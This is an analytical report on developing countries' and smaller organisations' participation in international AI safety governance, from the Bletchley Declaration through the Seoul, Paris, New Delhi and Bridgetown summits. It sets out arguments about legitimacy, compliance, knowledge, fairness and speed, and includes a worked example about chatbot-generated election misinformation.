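# How developing countries and smaller organisations take part in AI safety governance after the Bletchley Declaration

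## What the Bletchley Declaration said and who took part

The Bletchley Declaration is a short statement on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the first day of a two-day AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China signed, as did India, Brazil, Kenya and several other developing countries. Most of the world's governments were absent, and the hosts had chosen the topics and circulated a draft text before the summit began.

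Developing countries are the low- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Some writers call them the Global South or the Global Majority. Nearly all of them use AI models built by companies elsewhere. Smaller organisations, such as civil society groups, universities, independent research groups and small AI firms, are in much the same position. The declaration contains several promises to include both groups, and the value of those promises depends on their exact wording and on who took part.

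### Frontier AI, AI safety and AI governance

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction defined frontier AI as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the best models of the day, so a model that was frontier in 2023 is ordinary now. The term came largely from the industry. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Bristows, traces much of the summit's focus to a July 2023 paper by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and several policy organisations. That paper defined frontier models by their danger, as models that might have capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety".

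The UK government conceded that AI safety has no agreed definition, but defined it as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including physical, psychological and economic harms. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *The increasing impact of AI* cites a definition of AI safety as a branch of machine learning research that studies why systems misbehave and how to make them reliable.

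The British hosts adopted the broad definition of AI safety but planned a much narrower meeting. They concentrated on misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They argued that misinformation, bias and job losses were already being addressed in other international processes. A government mainly worried about biased or unreliable AI in its own hospitals therefore had a safety concern under the British definition, but one outside the summit's main subject. In the end, the hosts held a roundtable on societal harms on the first day.

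AI governance, the wider term, covers the laws, technical standards, institutions and voluntary commitments through which governments, companies and others steer how people build and use AI.

Very few actors build frontier models. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available ones come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. The picture was similar in 2023, although the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, named the United Kingdom as one of the top three AI nations, alongside the United States and China. She was speaking at a Washington event transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), and her main example of British strength was DeepMind, which belongs to Google.

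### Who came to Bletchley Park

Britain decided whom to invite to the summit. It said it wanted to gather "a small number of countries", along with academics, companies and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area". It planned for about 100 participants. About 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

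*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) ends with a list of the countries represented. The table sorts them by region and by their World Bank income group at the time.

| Region | Low- and middle-income | High-income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | none |
| Latin America | Brazil | Chile |
| Asia and the Middle East | China, India, Indonesia, Philippines, Türkiye | Israel, Japan, Republic of Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
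| Europe | Ukraine | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| North America | none | Canada, United States |
| Oceania | none | Australia |

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign, and Brazil and Chile the only South American ones, as press reports had indicated. Ten of the 28 signatory countries were low- or middle-income, or nine without China, which is itself a leading AI developer. Rwanda was the only low-income country, and no Caribbean, Central American or Pacific island state signed.

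Other official lists differ slightly from the declaration's. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees, from the day before the summit, includes New Zealand and omits Chile. A statement from the second day adds Mexico. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on its advisory panel shows that Britain had invited 30 nations, of which only Mexico and New Zealand are missing from the declaration's list. This explains most of the differences. Countries could also join the declaration later, as New Zealand did in October 2024.

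In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers described the signatories as representing a majority of the world's population and economy. That is correct, but China and India alone account for more than a third of the world's people. Of the UN's 193 members, 28 signed the declaration, or about one in seven.

Countries did not need a national AI strategy to be invited. Rwanda had one at the time, but Kenya and Nigeria did not (Quenum, 2023, *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities*).

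The organisations that attended were even more heavily drawn from rich countries than the governments were. The attendee list has 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 from industry. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that half of the industry group were headquartered in the United States. Leaving aside the Chinese participants, only three of the 86 organisations were based in a developing country: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, and Rise Networks, a Nigerian firm. Small size was less of an obstacle than distance. Donelan told the Brookings Institution audience that a few of the companies present had only about five employees.

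### What the signatories agreed to

Most of the declaration is about the risks of frontier AI. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies to address them. Only a few sentences deal with participation.

Capacity-building means helping a country gain the skills, institutions, data and equipment to use, assess and regulate AI. On this, the signatories "welcome development-orientated approaches and policies" that could help developing countries, but the sentence comes with no budget, deadline or responsible body. Funding came from a separate announcement on the same day. According to the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation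 and other partners would put £80 million into AI projects over five years, beginning in Africa, with £38 million of it from Britain. The British programme's goals included at least eight responsible AI research labs at African universities, help for at least ten countries in writing regulation, and making five or more African countries "globally influential in the worldwide conversation on AI". The declaration did not oblige anyone to start or continue this donor programme.

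In the same sentence of the declaration, the signatories note the importance of bridging the digital divide, the gap between people with good access to digital technology and those without it. They add that countries working together "should endeavour to engage and involve" many kinds of partners, but only "as appropriate". Under this wording, a government could invite no developing country to its next meeting and still claim to have tried.

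The declaration is firmer on research. The signatories "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety, and no verb in the document is stronger than "resolve". But the text does not specify who belongs to the network, who pays for it or what would count as inclusive. The network's first product was a report on the state of the science, which the countries present agreed to support on the second day. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the arrangements. Each country could have a representative on an advisory panel, while Britain chose the chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and supplied the secretariat. The report was to make no policy recommendations and only summarise existing research on frontier models, so a country that wanted new research on harms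 in its own schools or courts would have to get it another way.

The signatories affirm that those developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, took this responsibility to fall on well-resourced technology companies and the governments of the countries that house them. On that reading, a signatory with no frontier developer takes on almost no duty from this statement. It can quote the statement to the US government or to a company, but it can't do much more, because the companies were not parties to the declaration and the signatories only "encourage" them to provide "context-appropriate" transparency.

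The signatories also accept that countries may classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a signatory can regulate the harms it sees at home without departing from the declaration.

The declaration is not legally binding. It has no ratification procedure, reporting duty or penalty, and Britain published it as a policy paper. Quenum called it a "global convention", a phrase that usually suggests a treaty, but it is not one. The UK government noted that several participants expected voluntary commitments to need a legal footing in due course.

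### The smaller meeting on the second day

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's session produced the summit's most practical agreement, a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, Sunak was to convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" on 2 November while Donelan met her international counterparts. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the parties to the plan as ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union, and ten companies. None of the countries was a developing country. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that this agreement was also non-binding.

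Two of its clauses still concern other countries. The governments planned to share test results, where they could do so safely, with countries where a model would be deployed. They also said they would "as appropriate, look to support" the development of testing capabilities with developing country partners. The first clause is more useful, since frontier models are deployed in nearly every country, which gives those countries grounds to ask for the results.

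### Four levels of participation, and Kenya's place on them

This report distinguishes four levels of taking part. Attending means being present at the meeting. Being heard means that others record or respond to what a participant contributes. Setting the agenda means influencing which questions come up and what goes into the first draft. Having a say in the decision means that the outcome needs the participant's consent, or would have been different without the participant's involvement.

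Kenya is on every list of attendees, but it is harder to establish whether anyone heard its views, because the published summaries don't attribute remarks to countries. The UK government did record that participants raised the position of developing countries, which may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects. Kenya's delegates may well have been among those participants, but the record doesn't confirm it. Kenya's information minister does appear by name in the press release on the £80 million programme, which he welcomes. In the UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador*, a Philippine official similarly gave thanks for her country's inclusion and said that her department was "eager to learn and collaborate".

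There is no sign that Kenya set any of the agenda. Britain published the summit's five objectives on 4 September 2023 and the roundtable topics on 16 October. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries of the first day list eight roundtable chairs: two from Britain, one each from Canada, China and Singapore, and three from organisations in the United States. Britain also drafted the declaration. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that a British draft of 16 October had gone to attendees and that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before the summit.

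The wording changed in negotiations after that draft. "Dangerous" capabilities became "significant" or "harmful" ones, and the final text dropped a phrase about AI systems that might seek to increase their own influence. Kenya presumably received the draft and could have commented, but the Bloomberg report gives only the European Commission's requests for a process for international collaboration and an approach in line with its own AI law.

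Kenya's say varied by decision. It could have withheld its name from the declaration, but this gave it only a weak formal say, since the declaration went ahead without Mexico and New Zealand and would almost certainly have gone ahead without Kenya. It had no say in the testing agreement. It gained an advisory role in the science report through a nominee from its information ministry, and it later joined an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

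The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank based in Washington, could not sign the declaration but, by its own account, helped shape the summit's results. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), its staff worked with the British government behind the scenes, argued for an international expert panel and for testing models before release, and helped to sketch out the idea of an AI institute. All three ideas featured in the summit's results. Carnegie had reason to claim credit, but its president, Tino Cuéllar, did chair the roundtable on what the international community should do.

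## The objections of 2023, and the arguments for and against wider participation

Critics objected to the Bletchley summit before it opened. Some said Britain had invited too few countries, others that it had picked the wrong risks or left too little room for workers and civil society. The same people often made several of these complaints, but the remedies differ, since inviting more governments, for example, would not have brought in trade unions.

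### What the critics objected to

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Rishi Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that three British groups coordinated the letter: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions; and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation.

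In the full text, which the TUC published, the signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI". They described a closed event preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They contrasted these risks with harms that people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being unfairly profiled for a loan because of a postcode. They asked for the people most exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", which goes well beyond being heard and means sharing in decisions.

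Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, complained that unions lacked proper representation. The UK government's attendee list names no trade union, which supports her complaint. However, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, both signed the letter and had places at the summit.

The letter is weak evidence of what developing countries wanted. It doesn't mention them, and most of its examples would apply to Britain. However, one signatory was the International Trade Union Confederation, which has 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*.

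Lehuedé, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made the complaint about countries more directly in a post for the London School of Economics in the week of the summit. He thought representation was never a goal, given how few countries Britain had invited. His main example came from his research in Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago, Chile, where residents were fighting a planned Google data centre. They expected it to use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. He also mentioned Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour labelling data for AI training. The summit's two main subjects, misuse and loss of control, did not cover the water, minerals and labour that countries without a frontier developer were already supplying to the industry.

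The objection to the agenda had the widest support. Damini Satija of Amnesty International warned in *UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) against letting "speculative discourses" about existential threats lead the summit at the expense of people whose rights AI already affected. Twelve organisations and individuals who got into the summit made a similar point on its first day, in the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then to require independent testing and give people redress when AI harmed them. They also admitted that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for everyone affected, and asked for more voices from outside the Global North.

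Two of the twelve explained their worries in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*. Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that the main conversations left out harm to data labellers. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University feared regulatory capture, in which companies shape public policy to suit themselves. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher who did not sign, was more patient. She said after the summit that it had so far been symbolic, and that a binding agreement would need a more inclusive conversation (University of Oxford, 2023).

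The summit's programme included present harms, so Lehuedé overstated the case in writing that it would address only misuse and loss of control. The hosts held a roundtable on harms to society, which Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, described to MPs the following week in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) hearing. Researchers had shown the participants a model that gave less ambitious career or life advice when the user seemed to be working class. However, the testing agreement of the second day concerned the most extreme risks and did not cover present harms.

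Some later work on Africa holds that a country can address both kinds of risk. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) repeats the warning that a technical view of safety can miss social and economic harm, but it also calls for African views on large-scale risks. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), an analysis of AI policy in Africa, goes further and urges African governments to treat AI safety as their own interest rather than "a concession to external priorities". On that view, Bletchley's subject was less of a problem than how few Africans took part in the discussion.

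### Why the hosts kept the meeting small

Clifford said in October 2023 that attendance was limited because Bletchley Park is a small venue and he wanted a tight focus, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He limited the companies to those "building the most powerful models" and said the aim was to scrutinise them, not to shut others out. Sunak defended the summit's subject in a speech that Computer Weekly covered, saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risks yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about.

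Clifford also worried that a United Nations process would take too long. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he expected the models of 2024 to cost between 10 and 100 times as much as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and that neither governments nor developers could predict what those models would be able to do.

The UK government offered people who were not at the summit other ways to contribute. It held four official workshops with British institutions between 11 and 25 October, and it took questions on social media from anyone in the world. Its *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* calls this approach "inclusive and comprehensive". But the government had published the summit's objectives more than a month before the first workshop, and the roundtable topics before the last two, so contributors could express their views but could hardly set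 the agenda.

The hosts left bias and misinformation mostly to others, pointing to existing work at the OECD (a group of mainly rich countries), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7. Adan noted in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, an essay that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published shortly before the summit, that developed countries made up the vast majority of members in the first two. Kenya, which was at Bletchley, belonged to none of the four. This weakens the hosts' reasoning, because the harms that worried many developing countries most went to forums where those countries had even fewer seats than at Bletchley.

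To explain China's absence from the closed session on testing, Clifford told the MPs that the hosts had always planned a session for "like-mindeds only". He said that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets, and that the governments in the session had a long history of security cooperation. Separate markets don't explain the absence of India, Brazil or Kenya, where people were already using American models. Security cooperation at least partly explains it, because the tests would draw on secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats. The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees the test material, but a much weaker reason to limit who discusses which harms governments should test for.

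Clifford told the committee that questions about the gap between "AI takers and AI makers" and the place of the global south had come up a lot at the summit and remained unanswered.

### The case for wider participation

Adan's essay is the earliest careful statement of this case. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, restated it before the Paris summit of February 2025 on behalf of Encode, a youth advocacy network formerly called Encode Justice. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) sets the strictest standard of the three for what should count as inclusion.

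One argument for wider participation is legitimacy. Governments carry out voluntary agreements partly because they think them fair. A government that had no part in the drafting has less reason to think so, and it may suspect the drafters of protecting their own industries. Adan expects this suspicion to be strongest where the rules aim to stop technology from spreading, since such rules can seem to hold back development. Suspicious governments can stay out or join a different arrangement. Adan pointed to an AI study group within BRICS, the bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. At Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called for more "representation and voice of developing countries", according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

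The historical evidence for this argument is weaker than its advocates suggest. Adan cites two failed agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. But France's withdrawal in 1998 did much to end the first, and the European Parliament voted down the second in 2012, so a good deal of the opposition that defeated them came from within rich countries. Podar and colleagues use the UN's 2018 migration compact, which is a worse example because the news report they cite is about trouble in the United States and Belgium.

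The reasoning is still plausible without these cases, and it supports an early role in drafting. A signature adds little legitimacy if the signatory could not change the text. Okolo and Raji likewise argue that inviting countries to the sidelines, or asking them to sign agreements that others have drafted, is not inclusion. Legitimacy therefore requires that countries help set the agenda, but not that every government have a veto.

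Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of a book on global AI governance, thinks effectiveness is perhaps the strongest argument for wider involvement. The argument is that AI becomes cheaper to build over time, so abilities that a few countries have today will spread to many. Rules among the few will then stop working, because a single country with lax rules can undo them. Adan gives the example of software for designing biological molecules, some of which needs little computing power. If one country fails to stop the publication of a tool that helps people build biological weapons, every country faces the danger.

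Companies may also seek out lax rules, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. Podar and colleagues compare this with the 1980s and 1990s, when rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with weak environmental laws, until governments agreed on the Basel Convention to control the trade. The comparison fits better when a company sells or tests a risky system abroad because the law at home is stricter. It fits less well when a frontier developer moves its whole operation abroad, which is much harder because it needs huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and scarce specialists, although a small firm with a small model could move quickly.

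This argument supports giving countries a real say in the rules, but only if their refusal could wreck them. It gives little support to including a country that could not host a developer or a large data centre. It would also allow a small group to write the rules now and recruit the rest later. Adan answers that countries stay more committed if they join early, and that a first draft can lock in features that make wider agreement much harder later.

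Podar and colleagues also cite a case from 2008, when China exported milk and infant formula contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical. The scandal affected the health of more than 300,000 children, and 24 countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia imposed bans. The weak regulation was in the exporting country, so the case supports a different conclusion from the one Podar and colleagues draw, which is a warning about weak regulation anywhere. For AI, the exporting country would be the United States or China, and importing countries therefore have a strong interest in the rules there. The importers of 2008 also protected themselves by closing their own markets, which they could do without any role in Chinese regulation.

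A separate reason for inclusion is that people in developing countries see harms that developers and rich governments miss, because the harms happen where they live or in work they do. Adan mentions data labelling and problems that are less common in rich countries. Podar and colleagues cite M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, which lifted about 194,000 households out of poverty but also exposed users to new kinds of fraud and unclear prices. Policymakers in the region learned from dealing with these problems. However, M-PESA is a payment system, and Podar and colleagues do not show a case where that experience revealed an AI risk. Lehuedé's example of the residents of Cerrillos is better evidence, since they knew about the water because it was their own.

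Such knowledge justifies hearing from the people who have it, because those who write rules and tests need it. Where the programme omits a harm, it also justifies giving them a part in setting the agenda. It doesn't justify giving governments a vote, because the person with the knowledge may be a data labeller in Nairobi whose own ministry has never asked about her work. In that case, an extra place for a union or a researcher would do more good than one for a minister.

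The broadest argument for wider participation is fairness. When a company releases a model, people in other countries bear some of the risk without having been consulted. Adan considers it ethically important to give those countries a say in the design of the rules, because misuse, bias and job losses can affect them all. Podar and colleagues use the slogan "nothing about us without us" and add that 88% of the world's people live in the Global South. Exclusion can also cost money. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that when developed countries set the standards, countries that develop later pay more to comply and take part.

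Unlike the others, this argument supports a share in the decision itself, and it doesn't depend on a country being useful or dangerous to anybody. It leaves open who should speak, which matters a good deal when a government is buying the surveillance system, and whether a vote is the right remedy, since compensation might be enough for some harms. Okolo and Raji are more specific than most. They want rotating leadership posts, regional working groups "with real decision-making power", agreed measures of inclusion, and a procedure for complaints when the system doesn't work.

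### The case for a small group

Nobody has to be indifferent to poorer countries to defend small meetings. Adan, who argues for inclusion, set out much of the defence herself.

Small groups agree faster because each additional government brings its own interests and, where everyone must consent, can hold up the rest. Britain went from published objectives to an agreed declaration in two months. Talks on autonomous weapons under a UN convention began in 2014, and Chesterman describes their progress as halting at best, with long disputes over definitions. When models change every few months, a modest agreement now may be worth more than a very good one in ten years.

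The argument from speed has two weaknesses. Chesterman also observes that states more able to deploy such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding limits on them, so a small meeting of the most capable states might have stalled just as badly. And the Bletchley Declaration was agreed quickly partly because it was vague. Clifford told the MPs that the hosts had to keep it "relatively high-level". The argument applies better to the testing agreement, which was more concrete and had fewer parties.

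Some people also blame the wider summits after Bletchley for weakening attention to safety. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, succeeded partly because of its clearly defined scope. But every UN member eventually joined that treaty, so a narrow subject can be combined with wide membership.

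The argument from control is harder to answer. Only a few states can order a frontier developer to delay a release or change a model. Chesterman argues that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control the chokepoints: computing power, cloud services, and model development and deployment. The US government, for example, has restricted exports of advanced chips. If the aim is to stop a dangerous release next year, an agreement between the US, China and a handful of companies would largely achieve it, and 150 more signatories would add very little.

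This is true, but it shows only who must take part and gives no reason to exclude others. A government that has the power to restrain a company may also choose not to use it. Chesterman notes that the Trump administration declined to enforce a January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights. Countries that depend on such decisions have reason to want a forum where they can argue about them.

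Defenders of small groups also expect good rules to spread. Adan cites as precedents the EU's data protection law, which many countries imitated, and a global minimum tax that began among rich countries and grew to include more than 130 countries. However, Okolo and Raji report concerns that copied European rules may fit local norms badly and require more enforcement than a poorer state can provide.

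Velasco and colleagues proposed a two-track summit based on the case for a small group. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Countries might qualify for it through strong AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, a concentration of experts, or their own regulatory framework. The leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. Track 1 countries would set that track's agenda, and only they could host or choose the hosts. Track 2 would bring in more countries to discuss AI in the public interest. Kenya could therefore attend and speak on Track 2, but it would have no part in decisions on frontier models unless its experts or regulation qualified it for Track 1.

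Adan and two people from Google DeepMind are among the memo's thirty authors, although, according to the memo, not every author agrees with every recommendation. The design does make clear who decides. Its weakness is that existing members would review the entry criteria, so a country outside Track 1 would have to ask them to change the rules that exclude it.

The last objection is to invitations that carry no power. If a government attends a summit and signs a text it couldn't alter, the host can cite the signature as support. Clifford did this when he repeated to the MPs the ministers' line about a majority of the world's population. The government will also find it harder to complain later about what others decided.

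Smaller organisations run the same risk. On the second day, Amba Kak, the head of the AI Now Institute, warned government leaders and AI executives about the dominance of a handful of companies (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). There is no sign that her warning changed the testing agreement. The signatories of the CDT communique partly avoided the problem by attending and publishing their disagreement the same day.

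People draw opposite conclusions from this objection. A defender of small groups can argue that an openly small meeting is better than a large one staged for show. Okolo and Raji start from the same worry and conclude that the forums should share power. The objection does not fully support either conclusion. It is a reason to avoid attendance that others can present as consent, which a country can do by staying away, publishing a reservation, or asking for a defined role before it signs.

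### A worked example with two countries

Suppose a company in Country A releases a chatbot. Country B has no AI developer. Shortly before an election there, a political group uses the chatbot to write thousands of convincing messages in the main local language, all giving the wrong polling date. The company had tested for this kind of misuse, but mostly in English. The company has broken no law in Country A, and Country B's electoral commission doesn't know whom to call.

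The arguments give Country B quite different claims.

| Argument | What Country B can claim | Level of participation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | A part in drafting international rules on testing, before anyone asks it to sign them | Setting the agenda |
| Compliance | A say in the rules if the group could move its work to Country B to escape controls elsewhere; otherwise very little | Having a say, on that condition |
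| Knowledge | A channel through which its electoral commission and researchers can report harms and propose tests, with a duty on someone to reply | Being heard; setting the agenda if election harms are missing from it |
| Fairness | A share in deciding how much election risk is acceptable, or redress afterwards | Having a say |
| Speed | A short consultation, after which a smaller group decides | Being heard |
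| Control | Access to Country A's government, which alone can give the company orders | Being heard |
| Empty seat | A written role before it endorses any agreement on elections and AI | No endorsement for mere attendance |

None of these arguments justifies giving Country B a veto over the release. Fairness comes closest, but if every country had a veto, a chatbot available in 190 countries would need 190 approvals. A more workable reading of fairness is that Country B should help write the rule that covers all such releases. Country B could also ask for the test results, citing the clause on sharing them in the Bletchley testing agreement.

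Country B has a stronger claim to a hearing before release if the company publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, because nobody can reliably recall the copies and a complaint after the election comes too late. People in Country B can also run and alter the model themselves, so Country A now needs Country B's help to limit misuse. Country B therefore gains some bargaining power under the compliance argument, which previously gave it almost none.

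Country B has some power of its own in either case. It can prosecute the political group, and it can block the chatbot or set conditions for its use, much as importing countries closed their markets to contaminated milk in 2008. Blocking works reasonably well against a service that the company runs on its own computers, but much less well against a model that people have already downloaded.

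## Choosing among the summits

A government in Country B's position, with perhaps two officials who follow AI, can't send a team to every meeting. Since Bletchley it has had four large summits to choose from. Those in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi continued the series that Britain began in 2023, while Barbados and the United Nations held a separate summit in Bridgetown in November 2026. Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

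| Summit | Hosts | Who signed | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Safety promises from 16 companies; a network of AI safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | 61 countries, without the United States and United Kingdom | $400 million for public interest AI; a coalition on AI's environmental effects |
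| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China | Voluntary initiatives under seven headings |
| Bridgetown, November 2026 | Barbados and the UN | No negotiated text | A call to action; a proposed framework for managing AI risk |

### Seoul and Paris

Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, compared with 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley. The ten were the same rich countries that had joined the testing plan on Bletchley's second day. The day after the Seoul declaration, ministers issued a separate statement in the name of the EU and 27 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and India.

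The Korean and British organisers obtained two practical results. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks in time for the Paris summit. The ten countries and the EU also said they intended to link their AI safety institutes in a network, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. Kenya had signed neither that statement nor the leaders' declaration, but by early 2025 Velasco and colleagues listed it among the network's nine member countries.

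France made the Paris agenda much wider, adding tracks on subjects such as culture and the future of work, and ran open working groups in the months before the summit. The 61 signatories of the final declaration recognised a need to make AI more accessible to reduce digital divides. Britain and the United States refused to sign.

Paris also produced Current AI, a $400 million initiative for AI in the public interest, and a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI with 91 partners. The coalition included 11 governments, among them Chile, India, Kenya and Morocco, and took up complaints like those Cerrillos residents had made about their water. Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank, nevertheless reports a general view that Paris led to fewer concrete actions than the earlier summits. Among developing countries, India gained the most from Paris, since it co-chaired the summit and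 then hosted the next one.

### New Delhi: seven pillars and no mention of risk

India opened its summit to the public and drew 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit* describes how India divided the agenda into seven subjects, which it called chakras, and set up seven working groups to develop proposals on them. The same subjects became the seven pillars of the New Delhi Declaration, which pairs each pillar with at least one voluntary initiative. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reprints the full text.

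| Pillar | Voluntary initiative |
| --- | --- |
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in science |
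| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons on the adoption of AI |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI systems and a playbook on resilient infrastructure |

The endorsers "take note of" or "recognise" these initiatives but don't promise to fund, join or use any of them. They "remain committed" only to "advancing our shared aspirations". The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. The pillar on secure and trusted AI consists of two short paragraphs, in which the endorsers recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". For a government that cannot yet test models itself, the Trusted AI Commons is probably the most useful item on the list, because anyone may use and adapt its tools.

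The wording hardly changed in the last nine days before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft, sent to EU delegations on 10 February, that matches the final text of 19 February except for spelling and minor grammar corrections. A minister who waited until the summit to propose a sentence about election harms would therefore have been too late.

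Reported counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers range from 88 to 91. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, so headlines about "88 countries" were slightly wrong. More signed later. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and organisations. A partial list in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* includes Senegal, Peru and Nepal, none of which had signed at Bletchley.

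The United States endorsed this declaration a year after refusing the one in Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that Washington may still accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. Kratsios also presented a programme to export American chips, cloud services and models to countries that want AI systems under their own control, with finance from several US agencies. A ministry short of equipment may have found this the most concrete offer of the week, although it would leave the country dependent on American suppliers.

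At New Delhi, frontier developers made voluntary commitments to share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their models and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. These commitments have less to do with catastrophic risk than those made at Seoul, but a developing country can check them more easily, for instance by asking a company for its test results in the country's main language. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was glad that there were "any commitments at all" and wanted countries to turn the voluntary agreements into binding law (eNCA, 2026).

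Research ICT Africa credited India with a more representative group of signatories but found the governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It complained that the declaration offered little on how to close gaps in infrastructure, computing power and capital, and that the New Delhi summit, unlike the one in Paris, created no new coalition of governments. It also credited the signatories with committing to adopt frameworks for sovereign AI and cross-border digital public infrastructure, but the declaration contains no such commitment.

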